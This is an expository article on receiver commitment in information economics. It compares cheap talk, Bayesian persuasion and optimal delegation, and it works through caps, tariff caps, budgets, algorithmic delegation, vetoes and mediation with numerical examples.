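# Receiver commitment: delegation and decision rules fixed in advance

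## What does it mean for the party without the information to commit?

In receiver commitment, the party with the right to decide binds itself before it hears from the party with the information. It either fixes how it will act on what it hears, or fixes a list of actions and lets the informed party pick one. The idea comes from the economics of information, and it matters wherever the informed party has its own reasons to steer the decision.

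An investor asks a financial adviser how much of her savings to put into a fund. The right amount depends on things that the adviser understands and she does not. In *The Economics of Advice* (2011), the adviser wants the amount to be roughly right, because good advice brings repeat custom and favourable publicity. He also wants it to be somewhat larger than right, because he earns commissions. The investor knows this and cannot check his recommendation, but she decides how much to invest.

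The investor is the *principal*, the party that lacks the information and holds the right to decide. In models of communication, she is called the *receiver*. The adviser is the *agent*, or *sender*. The *state* is the fact only he observes, here the right amount to invest. The *report* is what he tells her, and the *action* is what she does. His *bias* is the distance between the action he wants and the action she wants in the same state. A *commitment* is a limit that a party places on its own later conduct and cannot lift, even if it later wants to. A *decision rule* is a plan, fixed before any report arrives, that assigns an action to each possible report.

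This setting excludes payments, so the investor cannot offer the adviser a higher fee for recommending less, which might otherwise offset his bias. She can choose only how to respond to him, and what she can achieve depends on who can make a binding promise, and when.

| Arrangement | Opening move | Next | Last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk: nobody commits | The agent observes the state | The agent sends any report it likes | The principal takes the action it now thinks best |
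| Sender commitment: Bayesian persuasion | The agent, still ignorant of the state, fixes a way of disclosing it | The disclosure runs as fixed | The principal takes the action it now thinks best |
| Receiver commitment: delegation | The principal fixes a decision rule or a list of permitted actions | The agent observes the state, then reports or picks | The action follows from the rule or the pick |

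Wolitzky (2024), in the MIT course slides *Lecture 4*, distinguishes delegation from persuasion by whose incentives constrain the outcome. Under cheap talk, the agent must want to send its report given how the principal will respond, and the principal must want to respond that way given what the report implies. Delegation removes the principal's constraint and persuasion removes the agent's, so both make more outcomes possible than cheap talk does.

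### The standard example, and why honesty fails in it

Most of the theory uses one simple model. The state θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the principal takes action a, the two parties suffer these losses:

- principal: (a − θ)²
- agent: (a − θ − b)²

The principal therefore wants a = θ and the agent wants a = θ + b, where b is the same positive number in every state. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) calls this the uniform–quadratic–constant setting and notes that much of the delegation literature uses it. If a is the share of the investor's savings that goes into the fund and b = 0.1, the adviser always wants that share to be ten percentage points higher than is best for the investor. Squaring the distance penalizes large errors disproportionately. It also means that a principal who is unsure of the state does best to set a to the average of the states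 she still considers possible.

Suppose now that nobody can commit and that the agent tells the truth, so the principal believes each report and acts on it. When the state is 0.4, the agent wants 0.5, so he reports 0.5 and gets it. If the principal anticipates this and subtracts 0.1 from every report, the agent adds 0.2 instead. Using different messages doesn't help either. If any set of messages revealed the state exactly, the principal would match it, and the agent would then send the message for a slightly higher state.

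The argument depends on there being a slightly higher state that the agent can claim. Wolitzky gives an example with four states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. An agent in state 0 who claims to be in state 1/4 moves the action from 3/16 below his wish to 1/16 above it, so he lies. If the bias were below 1/8 with the same four states, the smallest available lie would overshoot by more than the truth falls short, and the agent would have no reason to lie. When the states form a continuum, there is always a small enough lie, so any positive bias rules out full honesty.

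### What gets through without commitment

Some information still passes, provided the agent speaks coarsely. Let b = 0.1 and let the agent use only two messages, "low" for states below some cut-off x and "high" for states above it. On hearing "low" the principal takes the middle of the lower interval, x/2. On hearing "high" she takes the middle of the upper one, (1 + x)/2. For the agent to use the messages as intended, he must be indifferent between them when the state is exactly x. His preferred action there, x + 0.1, must lie halfway between the two actions on offer:

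x + 0.1 = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2] = ¼ + x/2

This gives a cut-off of x = 0.3, and the principal's actions are 0.15 and 0.65. At the cut-off, the agent's preferred action is 0.4, which is 0.25 away from each. He prefers 0.15 in any state below 0.3 and 0.65 in any state above it. The principal knows this and has no reason to respond differently, so neither party needs to promise anything.

The two intervals are unequal, 0.3 and 0.7 long. Since the agent is biased upwards, a low report goes against his interest, and the principal can take it as fairly precise. A high report is what he would like her to believe anyway, so it has to stay vague. In the standard example, each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b, which limits the number of messages. Two messages require a bias below 1/4, and three require a bias below 1/12, so at b = 0.1 at most two are possible.

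Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that this pattern is general. Under standard assumptions about preferences, in every equilibrium of such a game the agent in effect reports only which interval of a partition contains the state. (An equilibrium is a pair of plans in which neither party gains by changing its plan alone.) Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, later found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct version, so the theorem still holds.

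Cheap talk has more than one equilibrium. In one that always exists, the principal ignores the agent and chooses 0.5, so the agent says nothing useful. Sobel and Crawford argued informally for focusing on the equilibrium with the most intervals, and Wolitzky cites later work that gives some formal support for this choice. Comparisons between cheap talk and commitment usually use that equilibrium, which favors cheap talk.

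In the standard example the agent also suffers from his own unreliability. In every cheap-talk equilibrium his expected loss equals the principal's expected loss plus b², so he would be better off, on average, if she learned more. But once he knows the state, he cannot resist shading the report.

### When the agent commits

In the standard example, an agent who could commit before learning the state would promise to disclose everything. He loses b² whatever he discloses, so the best he can do is bring the principal's loss to zero. Sender commitment therefore benefits both sides. With different preferences, it can benefit the agent alone. The usual example is the prosecutor facing a judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011).

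A judge and a prosecutor both know that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she considers both kinds of error equally bad, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least one half. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses the investigation (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order), and he must by law report its full outcome.

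The prosecutor's best investigation always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty. When the defendant is innocent, it points to guilt with probability 3/7 and to innocence with probability 4/7. A finding of guilt then occurs with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of those findings concern guilty defendants, so a judge who sees one puts the probability of guilt at exactly 0.5 and convicts. If the investigation incriminated half of the innocent defendants, that probability would drop to about 0.46 and she would acquit everyone. If it incriminated fewer than 3/7 of them, the prosecutor would get fewer convictions.

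The judge convicts 60 percent of defendants even though she knows that 70 percent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Her reasoning is still correct, because correct reasoning about evidence requires only that her possible later beliefs average out to her initial one. She starts with a 0.3 probability of guilt, and the investigation moves it to 0.5 with probability 0.6 and to 0 with probability 0.4, which averages to 0.3.

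Kamenica and Lin (2025) compare this result with the alternatives in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*. If the prosecutor merely talks, the judge ignores him and always acquits. If he must use a fully revealing investigation, she convicts the guilty and nobody else. The last column of the table below follows from the same numbers.

| Arrangement | Probability of conviction | Probability that the judge is right |
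|---|---|---|
| No information, or cheap talk | 0 | 0.7 |
| The prosecutor commits to his best investigation | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| The investigation reveals everything | 0.3 | 1 |

In the middle row, the judge convicts all the guilty (0.3) and acquits four sevenths of the innocent (0.4), so she is right with probability 0.7. She would do just as well by acquitting everyone without an investigation. The prosecutor gets all the gain from the information because he makes a finding of guilt only just strong enough for her to convict. If she committed in advance to a stricter standard of proof, he would have to run a more informative investigation.

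The prosecutor gains only if he cannot change the result. Once he knows a defendant is innocent, he would like a "guilty" report every time, not just in three cases out of seven. If the judge suspected he could arrange this, she would learn nothing from the report and would go back to acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow call it a key assumption of their model that the sender cannot distort or conceal information once the result is known.

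### When the principal commits

In the standard example with b = 0.1, the principal could give the agent a list of two actions, 0.15 and 0.65, and promise to carry out whichever he picks. He picks 0.15 in states below 0.3 and 0.65 in states above it, which is the same outcome as in the cheap-talk equilibrium. A list can reproduce the outcome of any cheap-talk equilibrium in this way, so a principal who chooses her commitment well never does worse than one who only listens.

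Commitment also lets the principal achieve outcomes that talk alone cannot. Suppose she commits to allowing every action, an arrangement known as *full delegation*. In state 0.4 the agent picks 0.5. The principal knows his bias, so she can infer the state from his choice, and she would prefer 0.4. But if she were free to correct him, he would anticipate the correction, and his choice would no longer reveal the state. She learns the state only because she promised not to act on it, so she lets 0.5 stand. She accepts an error of 0.1 in every state, and in exchange the action follows the state across its whole range.

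A decision rule that does not involve chance can achieve no more than a list of permitted actions, as Ball and Gao point out. Under any such rule, the agent sends the report that leads to the action he likes best among those the rule can produce, so only the set of those actions matters. An investor who promises to invest whatever share of her savings the adviser recommends, up to half, has given him a list of all shares between zero and one half. Such a list is a *delegation set*, and its upper limit is a *cap*. *Optimal Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) reaches the same conclusion from contract theory, showing that when the principal cannot commit to payments that depend on what happens, her contracting problem reduces to choosing the set of decisions from which the agent takes his favourite.

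*Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2019) shows that the problem of restricting an agent's discretion is generally equivalent to the problem of restricting the agent's information, so solutions in one literature also apply in the other. A decision-maker can still have reason to care which side makes the promise, and the judge plainly does.

The delegation problem is older than the cheap talk model that textbooks now contrast it with. Ball and Gao credit Bengt Holmstrom's 1977 work with introducing it for the case of an informed agent. He submitted his dissertation, "On Incentives and Control in Organizations", to Stanford in December 1977, according to a footnote in Holmstrom (1979). The published version, "On the Theory of Delegation", appeared in 1984 as a chapter in a volume on Bayesian models (Holmstrom 2026, *Curriculum Vitae*), so the literature cites the idea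 under either date. *The Economics of Advice* treats his model and Sobel and Crawford's as the same abstract setting, except that the principal has full commitment in Holmstrom's and none in theirs. Holmstrom asked which actions belong on the list the agent may choose from, and proved that in the standard example the best list is a single interval.

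## Which actions should the agent be allowed to take?

Holmstrom's result concerns lists of permitted actions. A principal who can commit could also promise to discount high reports, round them, or disregard some of them, but a well-chosen list serves her at least as well as any of these promises. She can therefore find the best rule by considering only lists.

### Why a rule comes down to a list

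Suppose the investor promises to invest whatever share the adviser recommends, minus 0.1, and accepts only recommendations between 0 and 1. The adviser, whose bias is 0.1, knows the rule and adjusts his recommendations to offset the discount. In state 0.4 he wants 0.5, so he recommends 0.6 and gets 0.5. In state 0.85 he wants 0.95, but he would have to recommend 1.05 to get it, so he recommends 1 and gets 0.9. The rule only prevents him from getting actions above 0.9, and a promise to follow any choice up to 0.9 would do the same.

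The principal can replace any rule that involves neither chance nor payments with a list of allowed actions, since all that matters is which actions the agent can bring about through his reports. She can also turn a list into a rule by asking for the state and carrying out the listed action that the agent would choose in it. He has no reason to lie, because the truth gets him the listed action he likes best. The equivalence fails with payments, because she could then attach different prices to the same action. It also fails with lotteries, which in some settings do better than any list.

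The list of allowed actions also determines how the agent's action changes with the state. Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo (2025), in *Generalized Delegation*, describe the possible patterns as escalators and stairs, restating a result that Melumad and Shibano published in 1991. On an escalator, the agent takes his preferred action, so the action rises smoothly with the state. On a step, he takes the same action over a range of states. An escalator always joins a step without a jump. Between two neighbouring steps, the action jumps at the state where the agent is indifferent between them. With squared losses, his preferred action in that state is halfway between the two.

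### The best cap in the standard example

An agent who always wants more than the principal does calls for an upper limit. Let the cap be c. The agent wants θ + b, so he gets his wish in states up to c − b and takes c in every state above that. In the lower states the principal loses b² each time, and those states have probability c − b. In the higher states she loses (c − θ)². Her expected loss is therefore

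b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with θ running from c − b to 1,

which works out as

b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

As c rises, this loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)². The rate is negative when c is below 1 − b and positive when c is above it, so the best cap is 1 − b. The loss at that cap is b² − 4b³/3, for any bias up to 1/2. With b = 0.1, the best cap is 0.9 and the loss is 0.00867.

| Cap, with b = 0.1 | States in which it binds | Principal's expected loss |
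|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | above 0.4 | 0.04600 |
| 0.8 | above 0.7 | 0.01000 |
| 0.9 | above 0.8 | 0.00867 |
| 1.0 | above 0.9 | 0.00933 |
| None | never | 0.01000 |

A cap at 0.8 is no better for the principal than no cap, and a cap at 0.5 is far worse. Setting the limit too low hurts the principal more than setting it too high, because a tight cap discards information about a wide range of states.

Why 0.9? When the agent takes the cap, the principal learns only that the state is above 0.8. The average of those states is 0.9, which is what she would choose on that information anyway. Ball and Gao show that the same test identifies the best cap in a broader class of problems, with other distributions and with biases that vary. If θ̂ is the state at which the cap starts to bind, and losses are squared, the test reads

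θ̂ + b = average of the states above θ̂.

The principal doesn't want to revise the action when it is at the cap, but she does when it is below the cap, so the rule still depends on her commitment.

The principal restrains the agent only in high states, even though he wants an action exactly 0.1 higher than she does in every state. In states above 0.9 he wants an action above 1, which is too high for her in every possible state. Banning such actions can only lower his choice. But if she bans an action in the middle of the range, he moves to the nearest action still allowed, which may be higher.

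A short argument confirms that no list of any other shape does better than the cap. Ball and Gao write the principal's payoff as a weighted sum of the agent's payoffs in different states. For the standard example, in terms of losses, their formula becomes

principal's expected loss = b² + (agent's average loss) + b × (agent's loss in state 0) − b × (agent's loss in state 1).

This holds for every list. The principal's loss in a given state equals the agent's plus 2b(a − θ) − b², so her expected loss depends on his expected loss and the average action. Because he always picks his favourite action on the list, the difference between his losses in the highest and lowest states determines the average action.

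Only the last term reduces the principal's loss, so she gains only from disappointing the agent in the highest state. Let d be the distance between the action he wants in that state, 1 + b, and the nearest allowed action. To create this distance, she has to ban everything within d of 1 + b. Any further ban would only add to his average loss, and so to hers, so she should allow everything up to 1 + b − d. His average loss is then d³/3, and hers is b² + d³/3 − bd², which is smallest at d = 2b. The best rule is therefore a cap at 1 − b, with every action below it allowed.

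The same formula gives the principal's added loss from a gap in the allowed actions. Suppose she keeps the cap at 0.9 and also bans everything between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent then chooses 0.4 in half of the affected states and 0.6 in the other half. Her error is still 0.1 on average, but it now varies, and squared losses penalize variation. The gap raises her expected loss by 0.2³/12, or about 0.00067. Noam Tanner of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston gives the general intuition that lists with gaps produce payoffs with the same average as intervals but a wider spread.

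The larger the agent's bias b, the lower the principal should set the cap. When b reaches 1/2, the cap is 0.5, the action she would choose knowing nothing about the state. The agent then wants at least 0.5 in every state, so he always takes the cap and she might as well decide alone. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list, credits Holmstrom with the broader result that an agent gets more discretion the closer his preferences are to the principal's.

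### When the list should have gaps

The case against gaps relied on the uniform distribution. A gap lowers the action in some states and raises it in the states just above them. A principal whose agent asks for too much gains from most of the reductions and loses from the increases. If both groups of states are equally likely, her losses exceed her gains. With b = 0.1 and a gap of width 0.2, the gap benefits her once the lower group is more than twice as likely as the upper one, assuming states are evenly spread within each group.

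So gaps can help the principal where the probability of a state falls steeply as the state rises. For a constant bias b, Ball and Gao rule out gaps when the density f of the state satisfies f′/f > −1/b at every state. With b = 0.1, the density may shrink by a factor of up to about 2.7 each time the state rises by 0.1. A smaller bias allows a steeper fall. Alonso and Matouschek (2007) similarly find in *Relational delegation* that when the bias is small, a cap is best for any smooth distribution, in a model where the principal can commit only in part.

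Kleiner (2022), in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, states the condition in a form that covers many cases. As in the formula above, each state has a weight, which measures how much the principal gains when the agent does better in that state. The principal wants to give the agent his favourite action where the weight is positive and hold his payoff down where it is negative. If the states with positive weights form a single interval, and all weights outside it are negative or zero, the best list is an interval of actions, possibly just one action.

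With a constant bias, this covers every log-concave density, including the uniform, normal and exponential. Once such a density falls at some rate, it keeps falling at least as fast, so a gap that is worthwhile at one point is also worthwhile everywhere above it and becomes a cap. A gap with allowed actions above it is worthwhile only if high states become common again further up. For example, the right share for an investor might usually be either small or large, and seldom in between.

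Gaps in the set of allowed actions can also help the receiver when the agent's bias changes with the state. Melumad and Shibano kept the uniform distribution and squared losses but let the agent's preferred action rise faster or slower than the state. In Ball and Gao's summary of their result, an interval is best unless the bias is very sensitive to the state, in which case a list of two actions is best.

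Suppose a timid adviser wants the action 0.35 + 0.3θ in state θ. He asks for too much in low states and too little in high ones, and always wants something between 0.35 and 0.65. If the investor lets him choose freely, her expected loss is 0.0408. If she offers only 0.25 and 0.75, he takes 0.25 in states below one half and 0.75 in states above it, and her loss falls to 0.0208. Neither action is ever his favourite, but without the moderate options he has to act on what he knows. In this symmetric example, offering the two actions beats free choice whenever his preferred action moves less than half as far as the state does.

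Such lists are familiar outside economics. Amador and colleagues mention hospitals that make volunteers choose among fixed shifts, and charities that suggest a few donation amounts. Their theorem gives sufficient conditions for these short lists to be optimal, and for sets that combine an interval with separate actions to be optimal.

The best list also depends on the number of possible states. In the earlier example with four states, an agent whose bias is below 1/8 has no reason to lie, so a principal who lists exactly those four numbers loses nothing. An interval would do worse, because it would let the agent add his bias in at least some states. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) shows that the best lists for finitely many states differ in structure from Holmstrom's interval and converge to it as the number of states grows. An interval suits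 a principal who can't say in advance which few actions might be right.

Alonso and Matouschek assume squared losses but allow any form of bias. They work out when delegation beats deciding alone, what the best list of allowed actions looks like in general, and exactly when that list is an interval. It is an interval if the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. One of their applications is regulating a monopolist that knows more than the regulator. An interval with an upper end is then a price ceiling, below which the firm sets its own price.

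### Tariff caps

Trade agreements usually set a maximum tariff and leave the actual tariff to each government. Amador and Bagwell (2010), in *On the Optimality of Tariff Caps*, explain this as delegation. When governments negotiate, they don't yet know how much political pressure each will later face from industries that compete with imports. Each government knows its own pressure by the time it sets its tariff, but the other governments can't observe it.

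In the model, a government maximizes a weighted sum of those industries' profits, consumer surplus and tariff revenue, as *Tariff Revenue and Tariff Caps* sets out. Pressure determines the weight on profits. The sum leaves out harm to foreign exporters, so the government wants a higher tariff than the parties would choose jointly, and they can't use payments to correct this. Like the adviser, the government has private information and an upward bias. A cap lets it respond to moderate pressure but limits the tariff when pressure is extreme. In a related model by Bagwell and Staiger, governments with the best cap sometimes apply tariffs below it, as expected when a cap binds only in high states.

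Squared losses are a convenient assumption but not a realistic description of a government's welfare. Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation With an Application to Tariff Caps*, strengthened this explanation by deriving sufficient conditions and necessary conditions for an interval to be optimal without that assumption. They then applied these conditions to trade under both perfect and monopolistic competition. Bagwell and Amador (2019), in *Delegation Theory and the Delegation of Tariff-Negotiation Authority*, used the same results to study the negotiating authority that the United States delegated under the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 and later laws. These papers show that a cap can be the best agreement under stated conditions, but they don't establish that negotiators chose caps for this reason.

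### Several decisions at once

A head office decides how much to spend on two projects. A manager knows the right amount for each but wants to spend b more on each. The two right amounts are independent, and each project follows the standard example. If the head office treats the projects separately, it caps spending on each at 1 − b, and it leaves the manager no discretion once b reaches 1/2.

The head office can do better with a rule that links the two projects. Suppose the amounts must add up to 1 and the manager decides how to split them. He would like b more for each project, but more for one now means less for the other, so his bias cancels out. The first project gets 1/2 + (θ₁ − θ₂)/2 and the second gets 1/2 − (θ₁ − θ₂)/2. Each amount differs from what the head office wants by half the difference between 1 and θ₁ + θ₂. However biased the manager is, the expected loss over the two projects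 is 1/12, half the 1/6 it would be if the head office spent 1/2 on each.

Kleiner proves that for any bias of at least 1/2, no other rule does better than this budget, even if the head office can also use lotteries. More generally, the result holds for two independent draws from any common log-concave density that is symmetric about its midpoint, provided the bias is at least half the width of the range of states.

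The best list has a more complicated shape when the biases are smaller. At b = 1/4, two separate caps at 0.75 lose 1/12 in total, as does requiring the amounts to add up to 1. Kleiner's best list loses less than either. Its boundary is a curve along which the manager may trade spending on one project for spending on the other at a varying rate. The curve bends inwards in places, so the manager may be allowed to choose either of two plans but not their average. A firm would probably not write down such a rule, so Kleiner's result is perhaps most useful as a benchmark for simpler ones.

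A budget works better as the number of decisions grows. With n decisions and a total fixed at n/2, the combined expected loss stays at 1/12, so the loss per decision is 1/(12n). With ten decisions, that is 0.00833, slightly less than the 0.00867 that the best separate cap achieves at b = 0.1. The budget's loss is the same for any common bias. Kleiner credits Frankel (2016) with a general version of this result, in which the loss per decision goes to zero as the number of independent decisions grows.

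The budget works because the manager wants more of everything and favours no project over another. If he were more biased towards one project, an equal budget would let him move money into it. Kleiner shows that when the biases are constant but unequal, an optimal budget must weight each decision in proportion to its bias. If the manager is twice as biased towards one project as another, each dollar spent on it should count twice as much against the budget.

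### When the options have no natural order

Allowing an interval of actions makes sense only if actions can be ranked from low to high and the ranking matters to both parties. Suppliers, job candidates and building sites often have no such order. *Algorithmic Delegation*, by Khodabakhsh, Liu and colleagues, studies the problem for any finite set of actions and states, and for almost any preferences.

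In one of their examples, a firm lets a machine operator choose new equipment. Items A, B and C cost 1, 3 and 4. The operator knows which of three equally likely jobs the equipment is for. The values of A, B and C are 2, 4 and 7 for job 1; 5, 6 and 4 for job 2; and 6, 7 and 6 for job 3. The firm cares about value minus price, and the operator cares only about value.

| Items on the list | Operator's picks for jobs 1, 2 and 3 | Firm's expected gain |
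|---|---|---|
| A (a budget of 1) | A, A, A | 3.33 |
| A and B (a budget of 3) | B, B, B | 2.67 |
| A, B and C (a budget of 4) | C, B, B | 3.33 |
| A and C | C, A, A | 4.00 |

The best list allows A and C but not B. B is slightly better than A for jobs 2 and 3 but costs 2 more, so the firm gains by removing it. C costs even more than B but is worth it for job 1. A budget could not produce this list, because any budget that covers C also covers B. The result depends on how the operator breaks a tie. He values A and C equally for job 3, and the calculation assumes that he takes A. If he took C, the list would yield only 3.

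With three items the firm can check all seven possible lists, but with thirty there are more than a billion. Khodabakhsh and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a manageable time as the number of actions grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If they are right, no efficient method can guarantee even an approximate solution within a factor smaller than the number of actions or the number of states, whichever is less.

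The principal can reach that bound without consulting the agent. If there are ten actions, at least one must account for a tenth or more of what the best list earns, and she gets at least that much by imposing that action in every state. So in the worst case, no efficient method can guarantee her more than she could get by deciding alone. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (2020) contains a similar result for a principal who chooses between two actions after seeing evidence. The better of two trivial rules achieves at least half of the best possible result, and in general no efficient method can guarantee much more.

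These are worst cases, and problems with more structure are easier. In one class of problems that Khodabakhsh, Liu and colleagues examine, the best rule ignores the agent, however well informed he is. The two parties' preferences have two parts: a value for each action, which they agree on and which doesn't depend on the state, and a part that does depend on the state, on which they are opposed. Whenever the agent switches from one action to another because of what he has seen, the principal would have preferred the opposite switch. She would do at least as well by drawing actions at random with the same frequencies, and at least as well again by always imposing the single best action.

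The equipment example belongs to a different class, because the value of each item depends on the job but its price, the source of disagreement, is fixed and known to the firm. The principal can then rank the actions by how strongly the agent is biased towards them and allow only those below a threshold. *Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2024) proves that if the values of the actions are independent of one another, the best threshold gives the principal at least a third of what the best list would. Finding the best list is still NP-hard, but finding the best threshold is easy, because there are no more thresholds to check than actions. A health service that relies on doctors to choose treatments could use a price cap to rule out the most expensive procedures.

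The best budget is guaranteed to earn at least a third of the best list's gain, and in the equipment example it earns five sixths. But even the best list can achieve far less than the principal would if she saw the state herself. Suppose each of ten treatments works with probability 1/10, independently of the others, and the doctor's fees rise so steeply from one treatment to the next that he always picks the most lucrative one on the list. The patient then gets a working treatment one time in ten, whatever the list contains. A health service that could observe the patient's condition would find a working treatment about 65 percent of the time.

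The guarantee also requires that the principal control the options. If the agent has an alternative that she can't forbid, and its value to her is uncertain, thresholds can give her almost none of what the best list would.

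## How much does a fixed rule gain over listening to advice or giving full control?

The standard example allows an exact comparison, because the principal's expected loss has a simple formula under each arrangement. The table gives this loss for a small bias and a large one.

| Arrangement | What the principal promises | Loss at b = 0.1 | Loss at b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | Nothing | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
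| Best cheap talk, one message | Nothing | 0.0308 | 0.0833 |
| Best mediator, advice not binding | Nothing | 0.0300 | 0.0700 |
| Full delegation | To accept any choice | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |
| Best cap (0.9 or 0.7) | To accept any choice up to the cap | 0.0087 | 0.0540 |

At b = 0.1, the best cap removes about nine tenths of the loss from deciding alone, and cheap talk removes a little under two thirds. Nearly all of the cap's advantage over cheap talk comes from the promise not to correct the agent. The limit reduces the loss by only another 0.0013. At b = 0.3, the limit matters far more because full delegation is worse than not consulting the agent.

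The agent also gains from the promise. At b = 0.1, his expected loss falls from 0.0408 under cheap talk to 0.0027 under the cap.

### Losing information or losing control

In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) found that a principal prefers full delegation to cheap talk as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. As Foerster and Habermacher describe the choice, she loses information if she keeps the decision and loses control if she gives it away.

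In the standard example, a cheap-talk equilibrium with N messages costs the principal

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

With two or more messages, the second term alone is at least b², which is her entire loss under full delegation. Delegation is therefore better for her whenever talk is informative. When talk is uninformative, her loss is b² if she delegates and 1/12 if she decides herself, so delegation is better if b is below 0.289. This threshold is the standard deviation of the state, which gives "not too large relative to her uncertainty" an exact meaning here.

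The advantage of delegation relative to cheap talk grows as the bias shrinks. The principal's loss falls with the square of the bias under delegation, but only about in proportion to the bias under cheap talk. At b = 0.01, the agent can use seven messages under cheap talk, and the principal still loses 0.0033, which is 33 times the 0.0001 she would lose by letting him decide.

### Vetoes and intermediaries

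Dessein shows that keeping a veto typically hurts the principal unless the conflict is extreme. Suppose b = 0.1 and a veto leads to the action 0.5. In state 0.55 the agent would like 0.65. If he proposes it, the principal infers the state and vetoes, because 0.5 is closer to the 0.55 she wants. He therefore has a reason to exaggerate the state by proposing a higher action, which gives her a reason to distrust such proposals.

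In one equilibrium of this game, the agent gets his favourite action in states below 0.4 and above 0.8, and the outcome is 0.5 in states between 0.4 and 0.6. Between 0.6 and 0.8 he proposes 0.9, because she would veto anything more moderate. The principal's expected loss is 0.0153, about 50% more than under full delegation. At b = 0.3 a veto does protect her, because she can limit her loss to 0.0833 by vetoing everything.

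*Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) cites work by Mylovanov showing that a principal with a veto can reach the best outcome if she carefully chooses the default action, which is taken after a veto. In the standard example with b = 0.1, the right default is 0.9. She then accepts every proposal below 0.9, because the default would be even further from what she wants. She vetoes higher proposals, because they come from states above 0.8, whose average is 0.9. The outcome is the same as under the best cap, but she has to commit only to the default. The paper also cites a model by Marino in which a veto beats delegation even at a small bias, because it discourages the agent from proposing certain poor projects.

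Dessein also identifies cases in which the principal does best to give the decision to an intermediary. Suppose the agent's bias is 0.3 and an intermediary with a bias of 0.15 decides after hearing from the agent. The agent's bias relative to the intermediary is only 0.15, so he can credibly send two different messages. The principal's expected loss is 0.066, lower than if she consulted the agent herself (0.083) or let him decide (0.090), though capping the agent's decision at 0.7 would do better still. In the standard example, no intermediary improves on full delegation when the agent's bias is 1/6 or less.

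### Why mediators add noise and arbitrators do not

A neutral third party can help as a mediator, who hears the agent and recommends an action that the principal may ignore, or as an arbitrator, whose decision binds her. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) solves both cases for the standard example.

They proved that with a mediator the principal's expected loss is at least b(1 − b)/3, for any bias up to 1/2, and that the best mediator achieves this. The calculation behind the proof gives a formula that covers cheap talk as well:

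principal's expected loss = [b(1 − b) + agent's loss in state 0]/3.

In the cheap-talk equilibrium at b = 0.1, the principal takes 0.15 in state 0 and the agent wants 0.1. The agent's loss in that state is 0.0025, so the formula gives the principal an expected loss of 0.0308, as in the table. A mediator lowers the principal's expected loss by reducing the agent's loss in state 0, and the best mediator reduces the agent's loss there to zero by getting him his favourite action.

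That is hard to do honestly. If a recommendation revealed that the state was close to 0, the principal would choose an action close to 0, which is too low for the agent. The mediator must therefore make a low recommendation less revealing. One of the best mediation rules that Goltsman and colleagues describe works as follows at b = 0.1. In one case out of 126, picked at random, the mediator disregards the report and recommends 0.1. In all other cases the mediator recommends

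- 0.1 if the state is below 0.04,
- 0.18 if it is between 0.04 and 0.32,
- 0.66 if it is higher.

On average, five of every six recommendations of 0.1 come from states below 0.04, which average 0.02. The sixth could come from any state, and these average 0.5. The overall average is therefore 0.1, so the principal follows the recommendation. Direct talk at this bias allows only two messages, and the noise allows a third. A mediator who only relayed or withheld parts of the report would add nothing, because the agent could do that himself.

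For biases up to 1/8, the two parties can do as well without a mediator as with one if they talk twice. At b = 0.1, the agent first says whether the state is below 0.2, and if it is, the principal takes 0.1. If it is not, the two exchange messages that work like a jointly tossed coin. With probability 4/9 the conversation ends and she takes 0.6. Otherwise he says whether the state is above 0.4, and she takes 0.7 if it is and 0.3 if it isn't. The risk that she takes 0.6 deters the agent from exaggerating when the state is just below 0.2. For biases between 1/8 and 1/2, Goltsman and colleagues prove that no conversation of fixed length matches the best mediator.

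Goltsman and colleagues show that the cap derived earlier is the best binding rule even when the arbitrator may choose actions at random. Suppose an arbitrator at b = 0.1 starts from the agent's preferred actions and lowers them by 0.01 in all states below 0.5. The agent would then exaggerate unless higher reports also led to more variable actions. The lower actions reduce the principal's expected loss by 0.00095, but the added variance raises it by at least 0.0075. An arbitrator can forbid the principal to exploit a precise report, so he doesn't need to keep the report imprecise as a mediator does.

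The mediation formula also limits what go-betweens with their own interests can achieve. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a minister hears from a junior official through a senior one with the opposite bias. The senior official filters the information, which can make the junior official more forthcoming, and the paper uses this to reverse Dessein's ranking. In the standard example, though, a go-between who only passes on advice cannot beat full delegation unless b exceeds 1/4, because b(1 − b)/3 is otherwise at least b².

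### Where the ranking fails

Dessein's result relies on a principal who can make fine adjustments to the action. If she can only accept or reject, she cannot partly correct the agent, and cheap talk improves. Garfagnini and colleagues model this case, which could describe a bank and a loan officer.

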